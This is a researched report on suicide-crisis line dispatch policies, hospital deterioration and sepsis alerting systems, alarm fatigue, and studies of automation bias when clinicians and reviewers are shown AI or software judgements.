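About 10% of calls in September 2025, or 46,000, ended before a counsellor answered. Not all of these were people in danger who gave up. State officials told GAO that a few people call hundreds of times a week and hang up until they get a particular counsellor. But the count leaves out anyone who hangs up before choosing a service from the phone menu. Tia Dole of the 988 Lifeline told Good Morning America that each additional menu option delays care and makes people more likely to hang up.

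The Lifeline's main measures stop when a counsellor answers, so they don't show how long emergency services take to arrive. Dispatch records do show whether responders found the person. Drapeau, who works for Vibrant, the nonprofit that runs the Lifeline, reports that a group of centres answered 1,968,317 calls between late 2019 and September 2023 and dispatched emergency services for 38,759 of them (2.0%). The caller had agreed to the dispatch in 43% of these cases and had not agreed in 42%. In the other 14%, responders couldn't find the person, which left the counsellor as the only help they had, if they were still in contact.

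These records have gaps, since centres reported voluntarily and only 20 were still reporting at the end. The centres also didn't all use the categories in the same way. An older comparison of four centres found that one dispatched emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but probably not enough to explain so large a difference, so a caller's chance of a police visit may depend a good deal on which centre answers. Drapeau argues that the Lifeline should define "imminent" more precisely and set a clear threshold for sending someone in person.

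### A helpline that leaves the decision to the caller

Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers answer a helpline in the United Kingdom and Ireland, respects an adult's freedom to make their own decisions, including the decision to end their life. If a caller has already taken steps to end their life, the volunteer keeps talking with them but doesn't automatically call an ambulance.

The volunteer will, however, call for help if the caller asks and can't do it themselves, or if the caller has given an address or phone number and then becomes incoherent or unconscious. The rule also doesn't apply to children and adults whom the charity considers "at risk". In 2023–24, Samaritans handled 3,790 concerns of this kind and made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as the police or an ambulance.

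The phone system supports the policy by hiding callers' numbers from volunteers. This protects people who want to talk without the risk of someone being sent to their home. But if a caller loses consciousness before giving an address, the volunteer can't trace them, even though the policy would then allow calling an ambulance. A service that wants to send help in such cases has to collect location information from everyone beforehand.

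### The dispute over dispatch without consent

The 988 Lifeline defends its policy of sometimes involving the police in a 2024 statement. It argues that suicidal people are usually ambivalent until the end, and that calling a suicide prevention service shows this ambivalence. Severe distress can also narrow a person's thinking until they see no other way out, and psychosis or drugs may impair their judgement further. On this view, a refusal of help during a crisis is a poor guide to what the person would want the next day. The eight callers who changed their minds mid-attempt are evidence of ambivalence, although they did so without emergency services being sent.

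This argument gives a reason to override a refusal, but it doesn't show that sending the police prevents deaths. The Lifeline itself acknowledges the "questionable efficacy" of a police response to suicide risk. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the US health policy organisation KFF, cites a study that found about 11% fewer suicide deaths than expected among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 launched. That doesn't settle whether sending the police helps, because even if the Lifeline caused the drop, its conversations, which reach far more people, could account for all of it.

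Opponents object to both the use of force and the lack of consent. Trans Lifeline, a US support line for transgender people, calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions in *The Problem With 988* (2024). When the national Lifeline stopped using the term "active rescue" in its 2022 policy, Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a magazine critical of psychiatry, that the policy still worked in much the same way.

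The danger from the police is real, but its size for crisis line callers is unknown. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports that mental illness or a substance use disorder was present in 21% of deaths involving police, while at most 5% of the population has a serious and persistent mental illness. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 21% includes milder illnesses and addiction. The 21% also covers police encounters of every kind, and a visit requested by a counsellor might be safer or more dangerous than average. The Lifeline requires training on police violence and discrimination, and on the trauma, shame and hospital bills that can follow a dispatch. A visit may also reveal a young person's sexuality to their parents, or put someone in more danger from a violent partner.

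Lost trust could do more damage than the visits. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults in which 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police. The centres in his data sent help without consent on about 0.8% of calls, or slightly more if some of the people whom responders couldn't find had also refused. But someone deciding whether to call doesn't know whether this will happen to them, and a person with a suicide plan has more reason to worry than most.

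In the same data, the centres recorded 66,209 calls at imminent risk and 16,402 dispatches without consent, or roughly one for every four such calls. If the policy of dispatching without consent deterred one person at imminent risk for every four who called, the Lifeline would lose contact with about as many people as it sent help to against their will. The Lifeline's records can't show how many people are deterred, because they include only people who called. A survey of people who had been suicidal and decided against calling would be a better source.

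Mobile crisis teams, which send mental health workers to the person, in some places together with police, are the main practical reply to the critics. The Lifeline requires its centres to look for such alternatives and to seek formal agreements with local teams. Crisis Connections' *2025 & Early 2026 Impact Reports* (2026) lists 6,129 mobile crisis dispatches in a year at one organisation in Washington State. KFF found that 34 states had teams available statewide in 2024, but some of the federal money behind the expansion runs out in 2027.

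These mobile teams address only part of the objection. They remove much of the danger of an armed response, but a person who is already injured still needs medical care. The Lifeline's policy also allows centres to send a mobile team without consent, which won't satisfy someone who thinks a helpline should never send anybody uninvited.

### What software could do, and what needs a person with authority

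Software could do much of the routine work. It could ask every ladder question in order, list the nearest mobile crisis team, give the supervisor a summary, and remind staff if nobody has confirmed that help arrived. According to an article in *Interconnected*, Crisis Text Line already has a model that predicts when a texter may be about to leave the conversation, so that a supervisor can step in.

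Safety plans are harder to automate. A program can suggest steps and write them down, but the plan depends on whether the person means to follow it. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* found that safety planning doesn't suit every caller, even when a trained counsellor leads it. Software could keep a conversation going until an ambulance arrives, but someone still has to talk to the 911 centre, correct a wrong address and notice if the responders have gone to the wrong door.

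Sending emergency services without a texter's consent requires a person with authority, because it overrides the texter's refusal and may put them in danger. The 911 centre needs a caller who can vouch for the request, and the texter needs someone who can later be held to account. Deciding not to send help carries just as much responsibility, because the texter could die if a supervisor accepts a safety plan that fails.

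A model might still help the supervisor decide. *Text Psychometrics* describes one that predicted dispatch about as well from the first three-quarters of a conversation as from the whole. But the study excluded texters who reached the top of the ladder and then calmed down, so the model hasn't been tested on the choice supervisors find hardest.

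## Hospital alarms for patients who are getting worse

A hospital patient can get help more easily than a texter in crisis, because nurses and doctors are already in the building. But a nurse on a general ward looks after several patients and may check each one's vital signs only every few hours. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) notes that warning signs often appear about 24 hours before a patient dies or moves to intensive care, and that staff sometimes overlook them.

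### Scores, thresholds and timed ladders

Hospitals have traditionally used early-warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. Each vital sign gets points according to how far it is from normal, and the total determines what staff do next. Hospitals across England use a score called NEWS2. For example, a patient scores 6 with 22 breaths a minute (2 points), a pulse of 112 (2), a temperature of 38.5 °C (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1) and everything else normal. None of these readings is extreme, but a total of 6 calls for an urgent review by a clinician. At 7, the patient needs an emergency assessment.

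NEWS2 ignores age, frailty and laboratory results, and it raises many false alarms. Statistical models that use more of the patient's record do somewhat better. According to a review cited in *MultiCardioNet*, staff using these models examine 4.9 patients for each one who is really deteriorating, compared with 7.1 when they use simple scores.

Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) write in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that British hospitals must have an escalation policy based on an early warning score. When a patient's score is high, the policy may call for a rapid-response team, made up of staff with critical-care skills who go to patients on ordinary wards.

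A timed escalation ladder passes an alert to someone else if the first person doesn't respond. For example, an alert might go first to the patient's nurse, then to the nurse in charge after 10 minutes, a doctor after 20 and the rapid-response team after 30. If each of the first three people responds in time to 70% of alerts, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, reach the team. On a busy night when each responds to only 30%, the share is 0.7³, or 34%, and all of those patients have waited half an hour. Escalation is therefore slowest when the ward is busiest. Shorter time limits would bring help sooner, but they would also interrupt senior staff with alerts that the nurse was about to answer. If staff can stop the escalation by tapping "acknowledge", it may end long before anyone examines the patient.

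Stanford Hospital skips the early steps of escalation. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alert that goes to the nurse and the physician at the same time and tells them to meet and work through a checklist. The required meeting makes it harder for each to leave the response to the other. The software predicts deterioration poorly. At the chosen threshold, about one in five alerts is correct, and the software catches about 20% of deteriorations.

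### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, has a reviewer check its software's alerts before ward staff are contacted. The software, called the Advance Alert Monitor, calculates every hour how likely each ward patient is to die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It flags patients whose risk reaches 8%. A flagged patient may deteriorate at any time in those 12 hours, even after only one, although *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls the flag a 12-hour warning.

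The flag goes to a specially trained nurse working remotely, not to the ward staff. This nurse reads the patient's record and, if necessary, calls the rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse examines the patient and contacts the physician, who can move the patient to intensive care, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse keeps following the case and checks that the hospital completes the steps, which a timed escalation sequence would otherwise do.

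Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, after trying it at the other two. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare flagged patients at hospitals where the system was running with patients who would have been flagged at hospitals that didn't have it yet. They calculated the scores for both groups afterwards from the same records. Patients reached the threshold in 43,949 hospital stays, of which 15,487 were at hospitals where the system was running.

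In that group, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the flag, compared with 20.4% in the other. After adjustment for severity of illness, differences between hospitals and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated an absolute difference of 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 patients flagged, and calculated that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year (interval 209 to 831). Patients who never reached the threshold did no worse, so the extra care for flagged patients doesn't seem to have harmed the others.

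The order in which most hospitals joined wasn't random, and mortality may have been falling anyway. Before adjustment, mortality after a flag fell by about 5 points on average at the first six hospitals, but by about 9 at the last six, which had used the system for less than four months. A general decline would produce this pattern, because the comparison at the last six is between a long earlier period and a very recent one. The adjustment for time trends should remove most of this problem if the statistical model is right.

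It is also unclear what saved the patients. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave, and they can't rule out that a broader change in hospital culture was responsible. They also couldn't establish when clinicians acted after a flag, so the length of Kaiser's handoff gap is unknown, even though their study is among the best evidence that a hospital warning system saves lives.

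The paper gives no costs, but its numbers allow a rough estimate of staffing. The 43,949 stays come to about 34 newly flagged patients a day across 19 hospitals, or one every 43 minutes, which a small central team can handle. A hospital working alone would have fewer than two a day and still need somebody on duty around the clock. The rapid-response nurses probably cost more than the remote ones, because each hospital had them available day and night with no regular patients of their own. Keeping one such nurse on duty at each of the 19 hospitals takes about 80 full-time employees, although a hospital that already has a rapid-response team pays for much of this anyway.

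The remote nurses keep most false alarms from reaching the wards. About eleven in twelve patients at the 8% threshold would not deteriorate in the next 12 hours. The extra step takes little time compared with that window, although it would be too slow for a cardiac arrest. It does not help patients the model misses, and the model's sensitivity at this threshold is only 49%.

### TREWS and the patients whose alerts get a quick answer

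Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, requires a fast response. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts clinicians directly through an icon in the patient list, without a pop-up or pager message. The clinician can open it to see why the software flagged the patient and record whether the patient has sepsis. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the developers followed clinicians' advice and made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This reduces the warning time in order to make the alerts more believable.

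Clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts. The researchers told Freethink, in *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, that most systems get a response to only 6% to 45% of alerts. Clinicians at the five hospitals evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three. Sending unanswered alerts to someone more senior after one hour would have escalated almost 15,000 of them, while waiting three hours would have escalated about 8,600.

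Roy Adams and colleagues then studied whether patients did better when clinicians responded quickly. Their 2022 study, summarised in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. This implies a fall from about 17.6% to 14.3%.

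However, patients did not receive fast or slow responses at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The comparison group includes patients whose clinician looked at the alert and wrongly dismissed it. Records from the same hospitals show that clinicians dismissed true alerts more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in general. These patients may be harder to save even with prompt treatment.

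A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Among 100 patients with typical symptoms, 12% die, and among 100 with confusing ones, 22% die, regardless of what anyone does with the alert. Clinicians promptly confirm 70 alerts in the typical group and 40 in the other. Mortality is then 15.6% among the confirmed patients and 18.7% among the rest. This 3-point difference is almost the same as in the study, although confirming the alert had no effect on anyone.

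Adams and colleagues adjusted for the patients' symptoms and severity, so this exact mechanism can't explain their whole result. But they could adjust only for differences in the records. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the patient looks ill in a way that no chart captures, and may already be about to order antibiotics. The confirmation would then be a sign of good care that would have happened without TREWS. Freethink gives another example, a short-handed or overwhelmed team that answers alerts late and also does everything else late. The bias can also run the other way if the patients who look sickest get the fastest answers.

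Kaiser's design avoids this problem because it counts every patient who reached the threshold, whether or not anyone responded. The TREWS result is good evidence that patients do better when clinicians recognise sepsis early, but weaker evidence that the alert caused them to recognise it.

### How many false alerts a hospital has to read

The most widely studied sepsis software comes from Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and the software missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

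The alerts could have improved care for only some of these 843 patients, since clinicians had often started treatment in time on their own. The software flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one whose care the alert might have improved. Healthcare Innovation, in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports that 60% of the patients the software missed got antibiotics on time without an alert.

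Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the disagreement in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way predicts when clinicians will notice sepsis, so its predictions are of little use to a clinician who has already noticed it.

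The number of alerts can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Some of the additional alerts may well have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses still had to deal with them during the pandemic.

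Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version at the same sensitivity. This is an improvement, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

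The new version also flagged true cases before clinicians ordered the first relevant test or treatment, by a median of 1.4 hours at one health system and 7.1 hours at another. A prompt response could save that time. If an alert at the first health system went unanswered for three hours, the clinician would usually have ordered a relevant test or treatment already. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

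### Measuring alarm fatigue

Prediction software adds alerts to the alarms from bedside monitors, which sound whenever a reading crosses a limit. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). That is one every 105 seconds, or one every 53 seconds for a nurse with two patients.

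Few hospital alarms require staff to act. International standards call an alarm actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) puts the share of actionable alarms in intensive care at under 23%.

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used video recordings to time nurses' responses to more than 11,000 alarms from 100 children. HealthDay reported in 2017 that nurses became slightly slower with every hour of their shift, and that those with less than a year of experience were faster than their colleagues. The median response took 12 minutes when relatives were in the room and 6 when they weren't, perhaps because nurses expected the family to call if something was wrong.

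Alarm fatigue would produce these patterns, but so would nurses learning which alarms matter. Only about 0.5% of the alarms, or roughly 55, were actionable, and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses responded to those in under a minute. No child was harmed by a delay. An average response time can therefore make nurses look careless when they are correctly ignoring alarms that need no action. Still, 55 cases are too few to show how often nurses ignore an alarm that does need action. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, but this figure doesn't show how many involved fatigue.

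For prediction software, the evidence comes mostly from response rates. Clinicians using TREWS were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as fatigue. Some clinicians may have examined the patient without clicking on the alert, so the true response rate was probably higher.

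### Trials and deployments in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent result comes from CONCERN, a system that uses nurses' behaviour to detect risk. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and at unusual times, and CONCERN turns these patterns in the records into an hourly risk score for the whole care team. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025) describes this as making nurses' instincts visible to others. Epic's first model also picked up on clinicians' suspicions, but it was flawed because it sent the alert to the people who already had them. CONCERN passes the nurse's worry on to a doctor who may not share it yet.

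The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Randomisation makes this better evidence of cause and effect than Kaiser's study or the TREWS study. But the trial randomised units, not individual patients, so chance differences between units matter more than they would if each admission had been randomised separately. A relative fall of 42% is also surprisingly large for a system that shows staff a score. Earlier warnings don't help much if there is no bed for the patient, and Peter Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

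Another randomised trial tested a display that showed how patients' risk was changing, and found no improvement in outcomes. Clinicians moved 11% of the patients into or out of the beds with the display, and sicker patients tended to end up in those beds, which undermined the randomisation.

Some trials measure whether alerts lead to earlier treatment. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. Only three of the review's 11 studies measured what happened to care or to patients after an alert, and the rest tested only the predictions.

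Hospitals are adopting these alarms without waiting for more trials. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation began using a model that predicts patient deterioration in May 2025, after checking its predictions throughout 2024, and was extending it across Duke's hospitals in April 2026. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts the rapid-response team directly when a patient enters the highest risk category. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (NJBIZ, 2026) reports that the health system's own study linked the alerts to fewer deaths.

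### What happens before anyone answers

While an alert is unanswered, the software usually just recalculates the score and may alert again, so any care the patient gets comes from staff. The TREWS icon stays in the list until someone opens it. Nurses continue their normal rounds, and under NEWS2 they should check a patient with a score of 5 or 6 at least once an hour.

An alert could order a test itself, so that the result is ready when the doctor arrives. Some emergency departments come close to this, with standing orders that let a nurse take blood as soon as screening suggests sepsis. TREWS and the Advance Alert Monitor leave such decisions to clinicians. If Epic's first model had ordered a blood test at each patient's first alert in the Michigan study, 6,128 patients without sepsis would have been tested. That might be acceptable for a cheap test on blood already in the laboratory. Giving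 antibiotics automatically would be much harder to justify, because they can cause allergic reactions and encourage resistant bacteria.

A few medical devices do act alone. An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock, because the patient can't wait for a doctor. Some pumps for opioid painkillers pause when a sensor shows that the patient is breathing too slowly. They can do this safely because the drug is a likely cause of the slow breathing, and a false alarm leaves the patient in pain only until a nurse restarts the pump. Pausing a pump wouldn't treat sepsis, because somebody has to find the infection and choose a treatment.

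## Experiments on reviewers who are shown a machine's judgement

How many of the software's mistakes a human reviewer catches depends on whether the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose the software misses 10% of dangerous cases and a person working alone misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 3% of dangerous cases. If the person looks less carefully when the software has raised no flag, and so misses 60% of the dangerous cases it failed to flag, both miss 6%.

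*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An error of commission is acting on a wrong flag despite evidence against it, for example by sending police to someone who was quoting a song. An error of omission is failing to notice or act on a danger because the software didn't flag it, as when a forum moderator skips a crisis message that was labelled green.

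### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

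| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group of radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

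These figures don't show how much harm a wrong suggestion does, because nobody read the images without a suggestion. The gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, that real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40 and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

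*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features that resemble an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Without AI marks, inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, compared with 7 of 30 when the marks were shown. For very experienced readers, the count was 19 both times. Experience may have protected readers better here because an expert can look at the marked spot and rule it out, whereas a suggested category gives the reader nothing specific to check.

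The total harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its mistake in 12 of those readings, a tenth of the wrong suggestions but 0.2% of all readings. Accuracy improved far more often than it fell.

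### Missing what the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied omission. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases on their own and again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (ten of the 14) without the software but only 39% with it. The share missed therefore rose from 29% to 61%, roughly as in the example above.

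The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That is a small change for such a large drop in detection, so perhaps the readers often saw the tumour but took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

With the software, readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. The software marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion and showed the score, so a low score may have reassured the reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case with scores of 10% and 35%, in which the number of readers raising a false alarm fell from six to two. But readers would also have cleared more healthy cases, and missed more cancers, if they had simply become less inclined to call anything suspicious. Everyone read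 without the software first, so the order of the readings could have contributed.

Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss a false mark. This supports a low escalation threshold, but readers were slower on cases with more marks, taking 25 seconds over a case with none and 34 seconds over one with four or more.

The habit of treating a missing flag as a sign of safety is hard to unlearn in a crisis service. In the example service, where the software misses ten crises a day, anyone with this habit is right about 9,650 times for every time they are wrong, and may never find out about the mistake.

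### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's mistakes could be more convincing because it presents its judgement in fluent sentences, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

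Doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three patients without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

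The course clearly didn't make the doctors immune. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show this because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group.

Specialists sometimes do better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a model's responses, though this figure excludes any they didn't notice. Cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall.

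People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors were given the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it impaired their accuracy to a similar extent. This matters when several people handle a case in turn. A police officer who hears that "a trained reviewer confirmed this" may defer to the reviewer, who may already have deferred to the software, and then neither person has made an independent judgement.

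### Evidence from people who assess risk

Much less evidence comes from suicide prevention and child protection than from medical diagnosis. Even *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* illustrates automation bias with a trial on physicians. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) concerns a crisis line in India, but the software drafts replies that counsellors can accept, edit or reject, and doesn't judge how much danger a person is in.

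The most direct evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to turn down the highest-risk cases. The fault sometimes set parts of a family's history to zero, which made the displayed score wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done in thousands of cases.

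Staff often compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They did less well with false alarms, investigating 57% of the cases that the software marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases it marked as mandatory. The overall rate of investigation was about 45%, so mistaken marks probably still led to unnecessary visits for some families.

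This is almost the reverse of the mammography result, in which readers missed what the software missed. The hotline staff had information the score lacked, because they heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the software was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether staff trained afterwards would do as well.

Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers heard the full report of each call and then, for a randomly chosen half of families, saw a score. The score was based mainly on the family's history and didn't take the new allegation into account. Children whose family's score was shown had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. On a broader index of harm, the improvement was only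 just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the true benefit could be small.

The teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they didn't achieve this by following the score. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they had less need to piece together the family's past and could focus more on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

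The diagnostic experiments therefore apply better to a reviewer who sees only the flagged message and the software's verdict than to a counsellor who is talking to the person. A radiologist can eventually learn from a biopsy whether a tumour was there, but a reviewer who dismisses a suicidal message may never hear what happened. That probably makes misplaced trust in the software last longer in risk work, although none of these studies tested this.

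### When people ignore good advice

Some researchers worry more about the opposite error. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The doctors either asked it the wrong questions or didn't use its good answers. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA which argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together. If so, human review would make the results worse in those cases.

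De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a system after seeing it make mistakes. They suggest that the type of task affects whether this or automation bias dominates. Automation bias appears mostly in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a tumour, where a person could in principle discover the right answer. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do, which everybody gets wrong some of the time. Assessing suicide risk involves both diagnosis and forecasting, because a message may state a present intention but the reviewer still has to predict whether the person will act on it.

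People also defer more to software when its answers are hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The software's record matters too. If six in seven flags are false, a reviewer has good reason to doubt the next one, and alarm fatigue strengthens the habit. The same reviewer can trust the software when it flags nothing, because it is then almost always right. A reviewer who wrongly doubts a flag or wrongly trusts the absence of one is likely to do nothing, so a person in danger may go without help in either case.

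The design of an alert can determine whether anyone considers it. In *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of telling clinicians that a patient might be at risk of suicide. An alert that interrupted their work led to over ten times as much screening as one that didn't, according to The Educated Patient's *Interruptive Alerts Boost Suicide Risk Screenings by Over 10x, Study Finds*. This result doesn't show whether clinicians can tell a true alert from a false one.

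Combining people and software can still be worthwhile despite both errors. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial with over 105,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The readers may still have made errors of omission, but the software's help outweighed them.

### Remedies

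The most obvious remedy for deference is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the software's opinion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors did this with questions about skin disease. Each wrote down an answer, saw a language model's answer with citations, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer. Judging first therefore doesn't prevent deference. It may reduce it, but the study had no comparison group that saw the model's answer straight away. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial that used AI for either the first or the second opinion, and doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources.

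Writing down a first answer also makes it possible to see when reviewers defer to the machine. Chanda and colleagues could count 110 wrong answers that the doctors corrected and 23 right ones that they changed to wrong ones. A crisis service could do the same, but if its queue contains only flagged messages, the reviewer knows the software's opinion before reading the message. To get an unaided judgement, the service would need to include unflagged messages in the queue, and reviewing them takes extra staff time.

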